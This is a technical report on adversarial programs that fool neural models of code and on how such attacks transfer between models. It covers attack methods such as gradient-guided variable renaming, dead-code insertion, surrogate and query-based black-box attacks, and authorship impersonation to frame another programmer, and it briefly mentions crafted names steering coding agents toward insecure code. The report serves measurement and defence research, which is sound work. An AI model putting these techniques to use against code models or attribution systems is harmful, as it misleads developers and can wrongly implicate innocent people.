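# Transfer of adversarial examples between neural models of code: untargeted and targeted attacks

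## Models of code, adversarial programs and the attacker's two goals

A model of code is a neural network that takes a program as input and predicts something about it, such as a fitting name for a function, the program's author, or whether it has a defect. An adversarial program is one that an attacker has rewritten so that it runs as before but the model makes a wrong prediction about it. Attackers usually craft the program using a model they can inspect or query. The attack transfers if the same program also causes a second model to make a wrong prediction. How often this happens may depend on whether the attacker wants any wrong prediction (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack).

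### What the models take in and put out

In the function-naming task, a model takes the body of a function without its name and outputs a list of likely names with a probability for each. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, trained a network for this task on 14 million Java methods (functions that belong to classes). Their software parses the body into a syntax tree, a diagram of how statements and expressions nest, with variable names and constants at its tips. It then collects paths that run from one tip to another, turns each path and the two names at its ends into a vector (a list of numbers), and averages these vectors using weights learned in training. The network uses that average to compute a probability for every name in its vocabulary. For a method that copies an array back to front, the top answer is "reverseArray", at 77.34%. Because variable names are at the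 ends of the paths, renaming a single variable changes many of the network's inputs.

*Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) introduced a different task, VarMisuse. One use of a variable in a source file is blanked out, and the model has to fill the blank from the variables that would compile there. The paper's best model filled 85.5% of the blanks correctly. The task helps find bugs, because the programmer may have made a mistake where the model's answer differs from the code. In RavenDB, an open-source C# project, a test checked twice that `clazz` was not null, when the second check should have been on `first`. Both variables have the same type, so the code compiled. The project corrected the line after the researchers reported it.

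The third task is authorship attribution. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, write it as f(x) = y, where x is a program and y is one author from a fixed list. The classifier computes a score for each author and outputs the one with the highest. The clues are habits of style: which names a programmer gives to variables, or whether she writes a `for` loop where others write `while`. Quiring and colleagues took their programs from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so that a classifier has to learn style and cannot lean on subject matter. The two attribution methods they rebuilt picked the right author out of 204 in about 90% and 88% of cases. (Only the second of these is a neural network; the first is a random forest, a vote among many decision trees.)

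More recent work uses language models for the same purpose. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 12,000 code snippets by 463 developers. They list plagiarism detection, copyright disputes and criminal prosecutions among the applications, so a wrong attribution could harm someone.

The number of possible wrong answers differs greatly between these tasks. The naming model chooses among about 200,000 names and the attribution methods among 204 authors, while a VarMisuse blank in the C# data has two to five candidates, at most four of them wrong.

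### Edits that leave behaviour alone

Attacks on image classifiers slightly change the brightness of each pixel. Pixel values lie on a fine scale, so the attacker can cap the size of the change. A common cap is 16 steps out of 255, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses for its benchmark. A person still sees the same thing in the picture, so the correct label stays the same.

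Code can't be changed by imperceptibly small amounts, as an image can. A variable is either named `array` or something else, and anyone who compares the two versions can see the difference. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces invisibility with the requirement that the edited program behave as the original did. Like the cap on pixel changes, this requirement is meant to keep the correct label the same. A function that sorted before the edit still sorts after it, so "sort" is still the right name.

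No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers allow only kinds of edit that should preserve a program's behaviour by construction. Renaming is the cleanest. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires that every occurrence of a name change to the same new name and that distinct names stay distinct. Dead-code insertion adds something with no effect on the result, such as an unused variable or a branch that never runs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues list eight kinds of edit, which also include unrolling a `while` loop, wrapping code in an error handler and inserting print statements.

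Some of these edits preserve behaviour more strictly than others. In one example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a model correctly names a method "indexOfTarget" but predicts "search" after two print statements are added. The method still returns the same value but now also prints text, so the two versions are equivalent only if we ignore logging. One of Quiring and colleagues' 36 transformations replaces a C++ string with a fixed-length character array, which they concede is not strictly equivalent. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the structural edits, such as reordering independent statements. Most programs in the usual benchmarks are fragments that cannot run, so Duan and colleagues make no formal claim of equivalence. They could check behaviour by running the programs in only one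 of their three datasets.

An attacker may also want the resulting code to look normal. Quiring and colleagues require readable code that a developer might plausibly write, so they rule out junk code. They also leave layout unchanged, because any formatting tool can change indentation and the attack would otherwise be too easy.

### The sorting function

The standard illustration comes from *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019). It uses a short Java method that sorts an array of integers by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order until no swaps are needed. The code2vec model predicted the name "sort" for this method with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to "contains", a name for a function that checks whether a collection holds a given element, with a probability of 99.97%.

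A dead-code edit also works on the same method. Yefet and colleagues restored the original names and added one line at the end that declares an unused integer called `upperhexdigits`, which changed the prediction to "escape".

| Edit to the sorting method | Predicted name | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | sort | 98.54% |
| `array` renamed to `ttypes` | contains | 99.97% |
| `array` renamed to `mstyleids` | get | 99.99% |
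| `array` renamed to `possiblematches` | indexOf | 86.99% |
| unused variable `upperhexdigits` added | escape | 100% |

Yefet and colleagues first picked an arbitrary wrong answer, then used the model's gradients to search for a variable name that would produce it. The odd-looking replacements all come from code2vec's vocabulary, so they are names that appeared in its training data.

The same method of attack works on the VarMisuse task, where it can do more harm. In one C# file, the right variable for a blank was `DestinationType`. Yefet and colleagues renamed a local variable in a different method of that file to `scsqbhj`, and the model filled the blank with `SourceType`. The renaming itself is harmless, but `SourceType` has the right type and compiles, so a developer who accepted the suggestion would introduce a real bug.

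### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

Let f be the model, x the original program and y the correct answer, and suppose that the model starts out right, so that f(x) = y. Let x' be a rewritten version of x that behaves the same way. An untargeted attack succeeds if

f(x') ≠ y.

A targeted attack succeeds if

f(x') = t,

where t is a wrong answer (t ≠ y) that the attacker fixed in advance. The starting condition keeps the model's ordinary mistakes from passing as successful attacks, and both Yefet and colleagues and Duan and colleagues attack only programs that the model already handles correctly. In the sorting example the target t was "contains". Had the renaming produced "get" instead, it would have met the first condition and failed the second.

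The reasons for choosing an untargeted or a targeted attack are clearest in authorship attribution. A programmer who wants to publish code anonymously needs the classifier to name anyone but her. This is an untargeted attack, which Quiring and colleagues call dodging. A malware developer who wants to frame an innocent colleague needs the classifier to name that colleague. This is a targeted attack, called impersonation. Impersonation takes more work because the attacker has to reproduce another person's habits as well as disguise her own. Some habits, such as a favourite variable name, are hard to guess without a sample of the other person's code, so Quiring and colleagues tested impersonation both with two files by the person to be framed and with none.

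These definitions need some adjustment for models that don't output a label. For models that summarise code in a sentence, Duan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the summary no longer shares any run of four words with the reference summary, which is an untargeted goal. In code search, a model ranks snippets by how well they match a query, and the attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* pushes an irrelevant snippet up the ranking for a query the attacker has chosen. This is closer to a targeted attack, although no label changes.

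The literature also uses these terms loosely. *A Small Leak Sinks All* (2025) describes its perturbations as targeted, but it requires only that the model predict something other than the correct label, which makes the attack untargeted by the definitions above.

### Surrogate, victim and access

The victim is the model that the attacker wants to mislead. The attacker's options depend on how much of the victim they can access, and *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three cases.

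With full access, often called white-box access, the attacker has the victim model's architecture and weights, so she can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would shift the output. With query access, she can only submit programs and read the answers. The answers sometimes include a confidence score for each label, which lets her see whether an edit is helping before the label changes. Without scores, she has much less information to guide her edits. Attacks with either kind of access are direct, because the attacker works on the model she wants to mislead.

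In a transfer attack, the attacker gets no feedback from the victim model. She uses another model, the surrogate, to craft the adversarial program, then submits it to the victim. The surrogate may resemble the victim closely or hardly at all. Yang and colleagues distinguish cases where the two models were trained on the same dataset, on different samples of the same kind of data, and on different kinds of data.

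An attacker has reason to use transfer against a closed victim because the alternatives are limited. Companies offer models such as ChatGPT through an interface that gives no access to weights or gradients, and as *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) points out, this rules out white-box methods. The attacker can still query the victim, as the attack by Duan and colleagues does. It tries many edits, reads the victim's confidence in the right answer each time, and builds on the edits that lower it most. But this takes many queries, which may give the attacker away, and it works only if the victim returns confidence scores.

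The attacker cannot query some victim models. Quiring and colleagues consider an attribution method run in secret, where the programmer's best option is to gather public code and train a substitute. In code search, the attacker plants a snippet in a public repository and waits for the search service to index it. A victim may also be open but too large for the attacker to compute gradients on. The code-search attack by Wang and colleagues uses CodeT5+, a small open model, as one of its surrogates, and its victims include the closed systems Voyage-code-3 and Gemini-3.1-Pro.

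An attack can combine queries and transfer. The attacker queries the victim to collect labels, trains a surrogate on those labels to imitate it, crafts an adversarial program on the surrogate, and transfers that program to the victim. Yefet and colleagues mention this route as a reason to take gradient-based attacks seriously even when the victim is closed.

In this report, "transfer" means that an adversarial program made for one model fools another. Yefet and colleagues also use the word for an edit that works on several different programs. For example, one unused variable called `introsorter` made code2vec label a number of unrelated methods "sort".

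*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that untargeted examples transferred easily between image classifiers, but that targeted examples generated with the methods then available almost never caused the second model to predict the target label. Whether code follows the same pattern is an open question, because edits to code change whole names and statements, and the number of possible wrong answers ranges from one to about 200,000. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their adversarial programs transferred between models.

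## How transfer is counted, and what follows from the definitions alone

The attacker crafts each program with a goal, and the researcher later decides which of the victim's answers count as successes. The goal and the success criterion usually match, but they can differ. If the programs were crafted to produce the name "contains", the researcher can count every wrong name the victim gives or only "contains". With the same programs and the same victim, the reported rate can be many times higher when every wrong name counts.

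### Two goals, four rates

| | Scored on any wrong answer | Scored on one particular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Crafted for any wrong answer** | error rate of untargeted programs | same-mistake rate |
| **Crafted for a chosen wrong answer** | error rate of targeted programs | target-match rate |

Untargeted programs have no chosen answer, so the upper right cell uses the wrong answer the surrogate gave. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, call it a "same mistake" when the victim repeats that answer and a "different mistake" when it gives another wrong one. They note that the same-mistake rate measures targeted transfer only if the attacker had chosen the surrogate's wrong answer as the target. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) defines targeted transfer without this condition, as both models giving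 the same wrong label. A rate labelled "targeted transfer" can therefore belong to either cell in the right-hand column.

Papers that study both goals mostly report the upper left and lower right cells. Liu and colleagues did this for images, counting how many untargeted images the victim still classified correctly and how many targeted images received the target label. Yefet and colleagues scored their direct attacks on code the same way.

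Many papers on code report results only for the upper left cell. The attack on comment-writing models in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) searches for replacement names without a target. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) also crafted adversarial programs without a target and counted wrong function names. An exception is *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025), which reports targeted transfer between models that compare compiled code.

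Papers omit the lower left cell most often, although the researcher already has the victim's outputs needed to fill it. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) fills it for images, reporting both an error rate and a target-match rate for every targeted attack.

### Target matches are a subset of errors

Take a fixed set of adversarial programs. Program x' has the correct answer y and a target t, with t ≠ y, and g is the victim. The error rate e is the share of programs for which g(x') ≠ y. The match rate m is the share for which g(x') = t. Whenever the victim answers t it has answered something other than y, so every match is also an error. Hence

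m ≤ e.

If s is the share of errors that land on the target, then

m = e × s.

Suppose the victim errs on 40% of the programs and each program has four possible wrong answers. If the errors spread evenly over the four, s is 1/4 and the match rate is 10%. The same error rate gives very different match rates for tasks with more or fewer answers:

| Task | Wrong answers | Match rate at 40% errors, spread evenly |
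|---|---|---|
| Defect detection (yes or no) | 1 | 40% |
| VarMisuse with five candidates | 4 | 10% |
| Authorship among 204 programmers | 203 | 0.2% |
| Function naming | about 200,000 | 0.0002% |

Real errors tend to cluster. If half of the victim's wrong attributions go to one programmer with a very ordinary style, an attacker who targets that programmer gets a match rate of 20%, while one who targets anyone else gets about 0.1% on average.

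Image classifiers do bunch their errors. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, found that 71% of the adversarial images that transferred ended up in one of the five classes the model had ranked highest for the unedited picture. There were 1,000 classes to choose from. (They also use a different convention: a targeted image counts as untargeted transfer only if the victim's answer is neither correct nor the target. Under that convention the two kinds of success exclude each other, and the inequality above does not apply to them.)

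When the victim model's errors are concentrated on a few wrong answers, only an attacker who targets one of those answers benefits. If a task has K possible answers and the target is drawn at random from the K − 1 wrong ones after the programs are finished, each error has a 1/(K − 1) chance of matching the target, however unevenly the errors are distributed. With an error rate of e, the expected match rate for a randomly drawn target is therefore e/(K − 1) if crafting did not steer the victim towards it.

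Comparing the match rate with chance is more informative than reporting the match rate alone. A 10% match rate on VarMisuse, with 40% errors and four wrong candidates, is no better than chance, because errors spread evenly over the candidates would give the same rate. A 1% match rate in function naming would be about 5,000 times chance. In a test by Inkawhich and colleagues with 1,000 classes and random targets, the weakest attack had an error rate of 23.1% and a match rate of 0.3%, which is more than ten times the chance rate of about 0.02%.

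Researchers don't always draw targets at random from all the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues picked targets by hand to be far in meaning from the correct label, which probably lowered their match rates. Yefet and colleagues sampled function names that occur at least 10,000 times in the training data, and a model may be more likely to predict a common name than a rare one.

### Programs crafted for different goals

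The inequality compares two ways of scoring one set of programs. The claim that untargeted attacks transfer more readily usually involves two sets: U, crafted to cause any wrong answer, and T, crafted to cause a chosen one. The claim is that e(U), the error rate of U, exceeds m(T), the match rate of T, but the definitions do not guarantee this.

The image results of Inkawhich and colleagues show that the inequality can fail when the two rates come from different sets of adversarial examples. With the same surrogate and victim, their best targeted attack hit the target 29.0% of the time, while their weakest caused any error only 23.1% of the time. Another of their attacks caused more errors than the best one (91.9% against 81.2%) but hit the target less often (21.7% against 29.0%), so which of these two transfers better depends on whether the researcher counts errors or target hits.

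The gap between the goals can be split into two parts:

e(U) − m(T) = [e(U) − e(T)] + [e(T) − m(T)].

The difference e(T) − m(T) comes only from stricter scoring and is never negative. The difference e(U) − e(T) comes from crafting examples for different goals and can have either sign. An untargeted attack may stop at the first edit that makes the surrogate answer wrongly, and an edit that barely works on the surrogate may not work on the victim. A targeted attack has to make the surrogate give one particular answer, so it may produce a stronger edit. If e(U) were 25%, e(T) 45% and m(T) 30%, the targeted attack would transfer better by 5 percentage points despite the stricter scoring.

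Splitting the gap this way requires the lower left cell, which is often missing. Liu and colleagues supply it in one test, where they submitted targeted images to the commercial classifier Clarifai. Of the images crafted on a single surrogate, 57% got labels irrelevant to the picture and 2% got labels close to the target, so scoring alone accounts for 55 points in that test.

With the same surrogate and the same permitted edits, the best achievable error rate is always at least as high as the best achievable match rate, because an attacker who wants any error can submit programs crafted for a target if those work better. But experiments compare particular methods, which may fall well short of the best, and they don't always allow both goals the same edits. Inkawhich and colleagues let targeted attacks change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255 and untargeted ones by only 4 or 8, because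 the untargeted task is easier. For code, an equal comparison would allow both goals the same kinds of edit, the same number of changed places and the same amount of searching.

### Tasks with two answers

A defect detector classifies code as defective or not defective, and a clone detector classifies two pieces of code as doing the same thing or not. Each input has only one wrong answer, so a targeted attack must aim for that answer. Every error is therefore a match, so s = 1 and e = m for any set of programs.

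The crafting goals coincide as well. If the surrogate gives the correct answer probability p, it gives the wrong answer probability 1 − p, so an untargeted attack, which lowers p, has the same goal as a targeted attack, which raises 1 − p. Under the usual training loss the two gradients differ in size, but both attacks move the input in the same direction. Defect and clone detection therefore cannot show a gap between the goals, however many models a study includes.

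Such a study may still find that it's easier to make defective code look clean than the reverse. When the attacked program is defective, exactly the same outcomes count as successes whether the attack is untargeted or has "not defective" as its target. The difference in difficulty is therefore between two groups of programs, and isn't evidence about the effect of the attacker's goal.

### Failures on the surrogate

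Some crafted programs do not fool even the surrogate. An unconditional transfer rate includes these programs, while a conditional rate excludes them. Suppose an attacker crafts 1,000 programs and 450 of them fool the surrogate. The victim errs on 210 of the 1,000, including 180 that also fooled the surrogate. The unconditional rate is 210/1,000, or 21%, and the conditional rate is 180/450, or 40%.

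Papers use both conventions. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, divides by all the examples generated, including those that failed on the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues also include the failures in the denominator, although their attack fooled the surrogate only 44.76% of the time. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines a fooling rate that counts only examples that fooled the surrogate. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for a conditional rate because an unconditional one also depends on both models' accuracy and on the attack's strength against the surrogate, which makes settings hard to compare.

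The choice between conditional and unconditional rates matters here because targeted attacks tend to fail more often on the surrogate. Suppose untargeted attacks succeed on the surrogate for 90% of programs and targeted attacks for 50%, and 30% of the successes transfer to the victim in both cases. Suppose also that programs that fail on the surrogate never succeed on the victim. The unconditional rates, counted over all programs, are then 27% and 15%, while the conditional rates, counted only over successes on the surrogate, are both 30%. The gap between the unconditional rates comes entirely from the different success rates on the surrogate.

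Conditional rates for untargeted and targeted attacks are hard to compare because they are computed over different programs. Targeted attacks may succeed mainly on programs for which the surrogate already had low confidence, and those programs may be difficult for the victim too. Comparing the rates only on programs where both attacks succeeded against the surrogate would avoid this problem.

An attacker who can choose among many programs can test them on the surrogate and submit only those that fool it, so the conditional rate estimates her chance of success. An attacker who has to disguise one particular file can't switch to another if the attack fails on the surrogate, so the unconditional rate is a better estimate for her.

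A study can also count several attempts as one. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), which attacks models that write code, takes only the tasks in each case that worked on the source model and counts the case as transferred if at least one of them also works on the other model. If each case had three such tasks, each with an independent 30% chance of transferring, 66% of cases would count as transferred.

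### Errors that any edit would cause

A victim may make an error simply because a program has an odd variable name or a useless line. The random-edit control measures how often this happens by making the same kind of edit in the same number of places, but with names or lines chosen at random. Only errors beyond that rate are evidence that the crafting transferred. In *NameTrap* (2026), which tests whether variable names can steer coding agents towards insecure code, crafted names succeeded in 31.1% of cases and random ones in 11.8%.

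Leaving out the random-edit control inflates the untargeted rate more than the targeted rate, unless there is only one possible wrong answer, in which case it inflates both equally. Suppose random edits make the victim model err on 20% of programs. The untargeted rate then rises by 20 points. If the errors are spread evenly over the possible wrong answers, the targeted rate rises by 5 points when there are four wrong answers, by 0.1 points when there are 203, and by about one program in a million when there are 200,000.

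An experiment can show a large gap between untargeted and targeted transfer rates even when nothing has transferred. Suppose the surrogate and victim have so little in common that the crafted names affect the victim no differently from random names. The victim might still err on 20% of the programs but almost never output the chosen function name. Without a random-name control, a paper would report 20% untargeted transfer and about 0% targeted transfer, which resembles the pattern known from images.

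Liu and colleagues tested random noise as a control for image models. Noise about as large as their crafted changes caused errors on 14% to 33% of images, depending on the model, and never produced the target label. The crafted untargeted images caused more errors, 61% to 95%, when moved from one model to another. Zhang and colleagues report no such control for code, so their untargeted rates include an unknown number of errors that random edits would also have caused.

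The control, which uses random edits, needs the same number of tries as the attack. If each random edit has a 20% chance of fooling the model, at least one of four independent edits will succeed 59% of the time. In a direct attack, where the attacker tests several candidates on the victim, the control should therefore get equally many tries, as in the baselines of Yefet and colleagues. In a transfer attack, the victim is tested on one finished program, so the control should get one random edit per program. The researcher should also score the control for both untargeted and targeted success, because a model that tends to predict a common name like "get" when it makes an error will sometimes match that target by chance.

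Ordinary mistakes on unedited code would also inflate the untargeted rate, so Zhang and colleagues scored each victim only on programs it had named correctly before they were edited. GPT-4 named 67% of the original programs correctly.

### Answers the victim cannot give

A target match is possible only if the target is among the victim's possible answers. The data of Zhang and colleagues contain about 14,000 function names, too many to fit in a prompt, so they gave each language model a list of 500 containing the correct name and 499 others drawn at random. This did no harm because their study had no targets. In a targeted study with the same design, a randomly chosen wrong name would be on the list only about 3.6% of the time, and the match rate could hardly exceed that however well the attack transferred. The researcher would have to add the target to every list.

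Clarifai's labels also differed from those of the surrogates, so Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether an answer came close. For one picture of a rose hip, the target was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai's labels included "Buddha" and "temple". Code search fits the table of four rates even less well, because Wang and colleagues measure transfer as a change in the similarity between a query and a snippet, which gives neither an error rate nor a match rate.

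Models that write names freely raise a similar difficulty, because exact comparison treats synonyms as different answers. If the victim answers "remove", this counts as an error when the correct name is "delete", although the answer is sensible, and as a miss when "delete" is the target, although the attacker got roughly what she wanted. Strict matching thus raises the untargeted rate and lowers the targeted one. Ozbulak and colleagues found the untargeted version of this problem in image classification, where about 84% of the transferred examples made from pictures of dogs and their relatives were misclassified as another class in the same group. They questioned whether such near misses should count as successful attacks.

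## Direct attacks on a single model: the gap that exists before any transfer

Targeted attacks on code succeed less often than untargeted ones, even when the attacker can work directly on a single model. This difference carries over to transfer experiments, so its size matters for interpreting them. Yefet and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. In one example, they made code2vec label a sorting method "contains" by renaming `array` to `ttypes`. They call their method Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP).

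### How DAMP picks a name

Code2vec keeps its variable names in a numbered vocabulary, with a learned vector for each number. The number itself has no useful gradient, because nothing lies between name 500 and name 501. DAMP therefore writes the name as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every name in the vocabulary: a 1 for the current name and a 0 for all the others. Multiplying this vector by the table of learned vectors gives the same result as looking the name up. But now the attacker can compute how the model's loss would change if she raised any entry slightly. (The loss is the quantity that training minimises. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the answer that counts as correct.)

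Let J(x, a) be the loss on program x when a counts as the correct answer, v the one-hot vector and η the size of the step. The model's weights stay fixed. For a target t, the targeted attack computes

v' = v − η ∇J(x, t),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to v. The untargeted attack uses the true answer y and the opposite sign:

v' = v + η ∇J(x, y).

The first step makes the target more likely. The second makes the true answer less likely, and it doesn't matter which wrong answer gains.

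The new vector v' has a value for every name in the vocabulary. DAMP picks the name with the largest value, renames the variable to it throughout the method, and runs the model on the result. Running the model is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing one name with another is a large change. If the prediction is still not what the attacker wants, DAMP computes a new gradient starting from the new name.

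To improve the odds, DAMP can follow several of the top names at each step, which makes it a breadth-first search. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues followed two names at each step and allowed two steps, so the search tries at most six names (two, then four). If none of them works, the attack fails. The dead-code version adds an unused variable with a random name at the end of the method, then runs the same search on that name.

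The two VarMisuse models that Yefet and colleagues attacked build names from characters, so for these models DAMP takes the gradient over characters and produces strings like `scsqbhj`. It renames only some other variable nearby, never the correct variable or the target.

### Function naming

Yefet and colleagues picked ten common names at random as targets and compared DAMP with simpler ways of choosing a new variable name, each with the same number of tries. They report robustness, the percentage of attacks that failed. The table shows success rates for renaming one variable, calculated as 100 minus robustness.

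| Goal | DAMP | Word counts | Copying the target | Random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any wrong name | 94.0% | 46.5% | – | 65.9% |
| "mergeFrom" | 89.6% | 91.0% | 27.2% | – |
| "init" | 51.6% | 25.7% | 15.5% | – |
| "run" | 48.5% | 59.1% | 4.9% | – |
| "load" | 44.4% | 14.5% | 13.3% | – |
| "remove" | 36.9% | 15.2% | 15.1% | – |
| "add" | 31.4% | 13.3% | 7.1% | – |
| "value" | 23.3% | 28.2% | 0.2% | – |
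| "size" | 21.7% | 22.1% | 0.5% | – |
| "isEmpty" | 21.0% | 1.9% | 11.4% | – |
| "clear" | 17.2% | 11.0% | 10.4% | – |
| average of the ten targets | 38.5% | 28.2% | 10.6% | – |

On average, DAMP succeeds 94% of the time when any wrong name will do and 38.5% of the time when the attacker has chosen the name. The gap varies widely by target. Testing only "mergeFrom" would have given a gap of about 4 points, and testing only "clear" would have given 77. Since all ten targets are common names, 38.5% may be too high for a target drawn from the whole vocabulary.

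Adding an unused variable works less well than renaming an existing one. The untargeted success rate falls to 78.2% and the average targeted rate to 17.2%. Yefet and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because an unused variable appears in only one place, while renaming changes every occurrence of a variable. With the weaker edit, the targeted attack loses more than half of its successes and the untargeted attack only about a sixth. If this pattern holds generally, transfer experiments that restrict the attacker to small edits will start with a larger gap between untargeted and targeted success.

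### Random names and word counts

Renaming a variable at random fools code2vec in 66% of cases. That rate comes from several tries per method, and a transfer attack gets only one. With six tries and the same independent chance each time, a single random name would succeed 16% of the time, since 1 − 0.836⁶ is about 0.66. Some methods are surely easier to upset than others, which pushes the average for a single name above 16%. The true figure therefore lies somewhere between 16% and 66%. An untargeted transfer rate in this range, with code2vec as the victim, might owe nothing to the crafting. (This is an inference; Yefet and colleagues did not test it.)

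The word-count method needs the training corpus but no model at all. For each variable name it computes

score = (occurrences in methods called t) / (all occurrences),

and then it uses the names with the highest scores. A name that appears almost only in methods called "mergeFrom" gets a score close to 1 for that target. This simple statistic did better than gradients for four of the ten targets when renaming ("mergeFrom", "run", "value" and "size") and for two of the ten when adding dead code ("run" and "value"). Most of its wins were narrow, but for "run" it led by more than 10 points.

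Some of the names DAMP selected look like associations that anyone could find in the corpus. In a method that counts matching strings, renaming the list to `orderedlist` changed the prediction from "count" to "sort". The name `upperhexdigits` produced "escape" as an unused variable in the sorting method, and again when it replaced a loop variable in a method that checks whether a collection contains an element.

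The word counts come from the data, not from any particular model, so other models trained on the same data may have learned the same associations. Targeted attacks might then transfer fairly well for "mergeFrom" and poorly for "isEmpty", where attacks using word counts succeed 2% of the time and those using gradients 21%. This is also an inference, and some evidence counts against relying on it. Yefet and colleagues retrained code2vec as a defence, using the original methods together with copies altered by one step of the untargeted attack. DAMP's success with "mergeFrom" fell from 90% to 1% on the retrained model, so an association that works on one model can be nearly useless on another that learned from the same corpus.

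Retraining also widened the relative gap between untargeted and targeted attacks. The untargeted success rate fell from 94% to 31%, and the average targeted rate over the ten targets fell from 38.5% to 7%. The untargeted attack succeeded a little over twice as often as the targeted one on the original model and more than four times as often on the retrained one.

### Two to five candidates

The gap between untargeted and targeted success rates is much smaller on VarMisuse. DAMP succeeded in 42% of untargeted attacks and 31% of targeted ones against GGNN, a graph neural network that passes messages between parts of the program. Against GNN-FiLM, a later design in which each message depends on both its sender and its receiver, the rates were 16% and 12%. The targeted rate is about three quarters of the untargeted rate for both models, compared with about two fifths for function naming.

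Part of the reason is that a blank has at most four wrong candidates, and sometimes only one. Yefet and colleagues also tried changing characters at random. GGNN then made an error in 3.8% of cases and chose the target in 2.2%. For GNN-FiLM the figures were 4.4% and 3.8%. The target made up 57% of GGNN's errors and 86% of GNN-FiLM's. Random edits lead to the target only by chance, so many of the affected blanks probably had just one or two wrong candidates. This is only a rough inference, because the percentages are small.

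The low success rates of random edits also make these models better victim models for a transfer experiment than code2vec. If programs crafted to fool GGNN also fooled GNN-FiLM 20% of the time, the effect of random edits could hardly explain that rate.

The difference between the two tasks can't be attributed to the number of possible answers alone, because the models also differ in other ways. Code2vec is shallow and has about 350 million parameters, while GGNN has six rounds of message passing and GNN-FiLM has ten, and both have far fewer parameters. A better test would keep the method the same and change only the number of answers.

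### Authorship of compiled programs

Meng, Miller and Jha (2018), in *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification*, came close to such a test. They attacked classifiers that identify a program's author from the compiled file, using features such as how often a given instruction or function call appears. They sampled between 5 and 100 authors from Google Code Jam and trained a classifier for each sample. For every test program the classifier had attributed correctly, they ran one untargeted attack and one targeted attack for each wrong author.

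The classifiers are random forests, which have no gradients. Meng and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the classifier and trained a small neural network on the same programs to supply gradients. They generated candidate adversarial examples on the network until one also fooled the forest. Because they checked the candidates against the forest, this is a direct attack, even though it uses a second model.

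Finally, the attacker edited the compiled file so that its features matched the successful candidate. One telltale feature was the text "in8.cpp", left over from a file name that contained the author's handle, paladin8. The attacker could overwrite this text without affecting how the program runs. More often, the attacker inserted function calls typical of other authors.

| Authors in the sample | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Wrong authors within reach, per program |
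|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 88% | 3.5 of 4 |
| 15 | 93% | 51% | 7 of 14 |
| 30 | 98% | 47% | 14 of 29 |
| 50 | 100% | 31% | 15 of 49 |
| 100 | 100% | 14% | 14 of 99 |

These results are usually summarized as success rates of 96% for untargeted attacks and 46% for targeted ones. Both figures are simple averages over the five sample sizes, so a different choice of sizes would have given a different gap. With five authors, the two rates are equal. This would make sense if no attack worked on about 12% of the programs and the rest could be misattributed to any author in the sample.

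The last column multiplies the targeted success rate by the number of wrong authors. It shows that with 30 or more authors, the attacker could make the average program look like the work of about 14 other people, regardless of the total. The targeted rate falls because those 14 or so are a smaller share of a larger group. An attacker willing to frame anyone therefore does nearly as well as one who only wants to hide, but one who has to frame a particular person will usually fail when there are 100 candidates.

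The gap also depends on how good the search is. Every failed untargeted attack failed because Meng and colleagues had no way to edit certain features, such as those that describe a program's control flow. This explained only about 34% of the failed targeted attacks. In the rest, the gradient search could not find a set of feature counts that a real program could have and that also led to the target. A better search might therefore raise the targeted rate, while the untargeted rate has almost no room to rise. Random changes, with up to 5,000 tries per program, worked reasonably well for untargeted attacks as long as they preserved which features occur together, but they had little success in targeted attacks.

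Attacks on models that identify who wrote a piece of source code show a similar gap. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports success rates for the SHIELD attack of over 95.5% when untargeted and 66% when targeted. The untargeted attack by Quiring and colleagues succeeded for almost every author.

Some untargeted attacks are targeted attacks in which the attacker is free to choose the target. The untargeted attack in *RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) works this way. The attacker works out how many lines she would have to change to imitate each of the other authors, uses this to estimate which imitation is most likely to cause a misattribution, and carries out that one. Li and colleagues divide targeted successes by all test programs but untargeted successes by only those that the classifier had attributed correctly, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

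### Similarity between compiled functions

A binary similarity model takes two compiled functions and outputs a score for how alike they are. Analysts use it to rank a pool of known functions by their similarity to a function they submit. Capozzi, Tang and colleagues attacked eight of these models in *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems*. Their attacker can't see the weights or the training data, but she can query the model without limit and read the exact score. In each of 30 rounds, she tries many edits, such as adding a branch that never runs, and usually keeps the one that moves the score furthest in the direction she wants.

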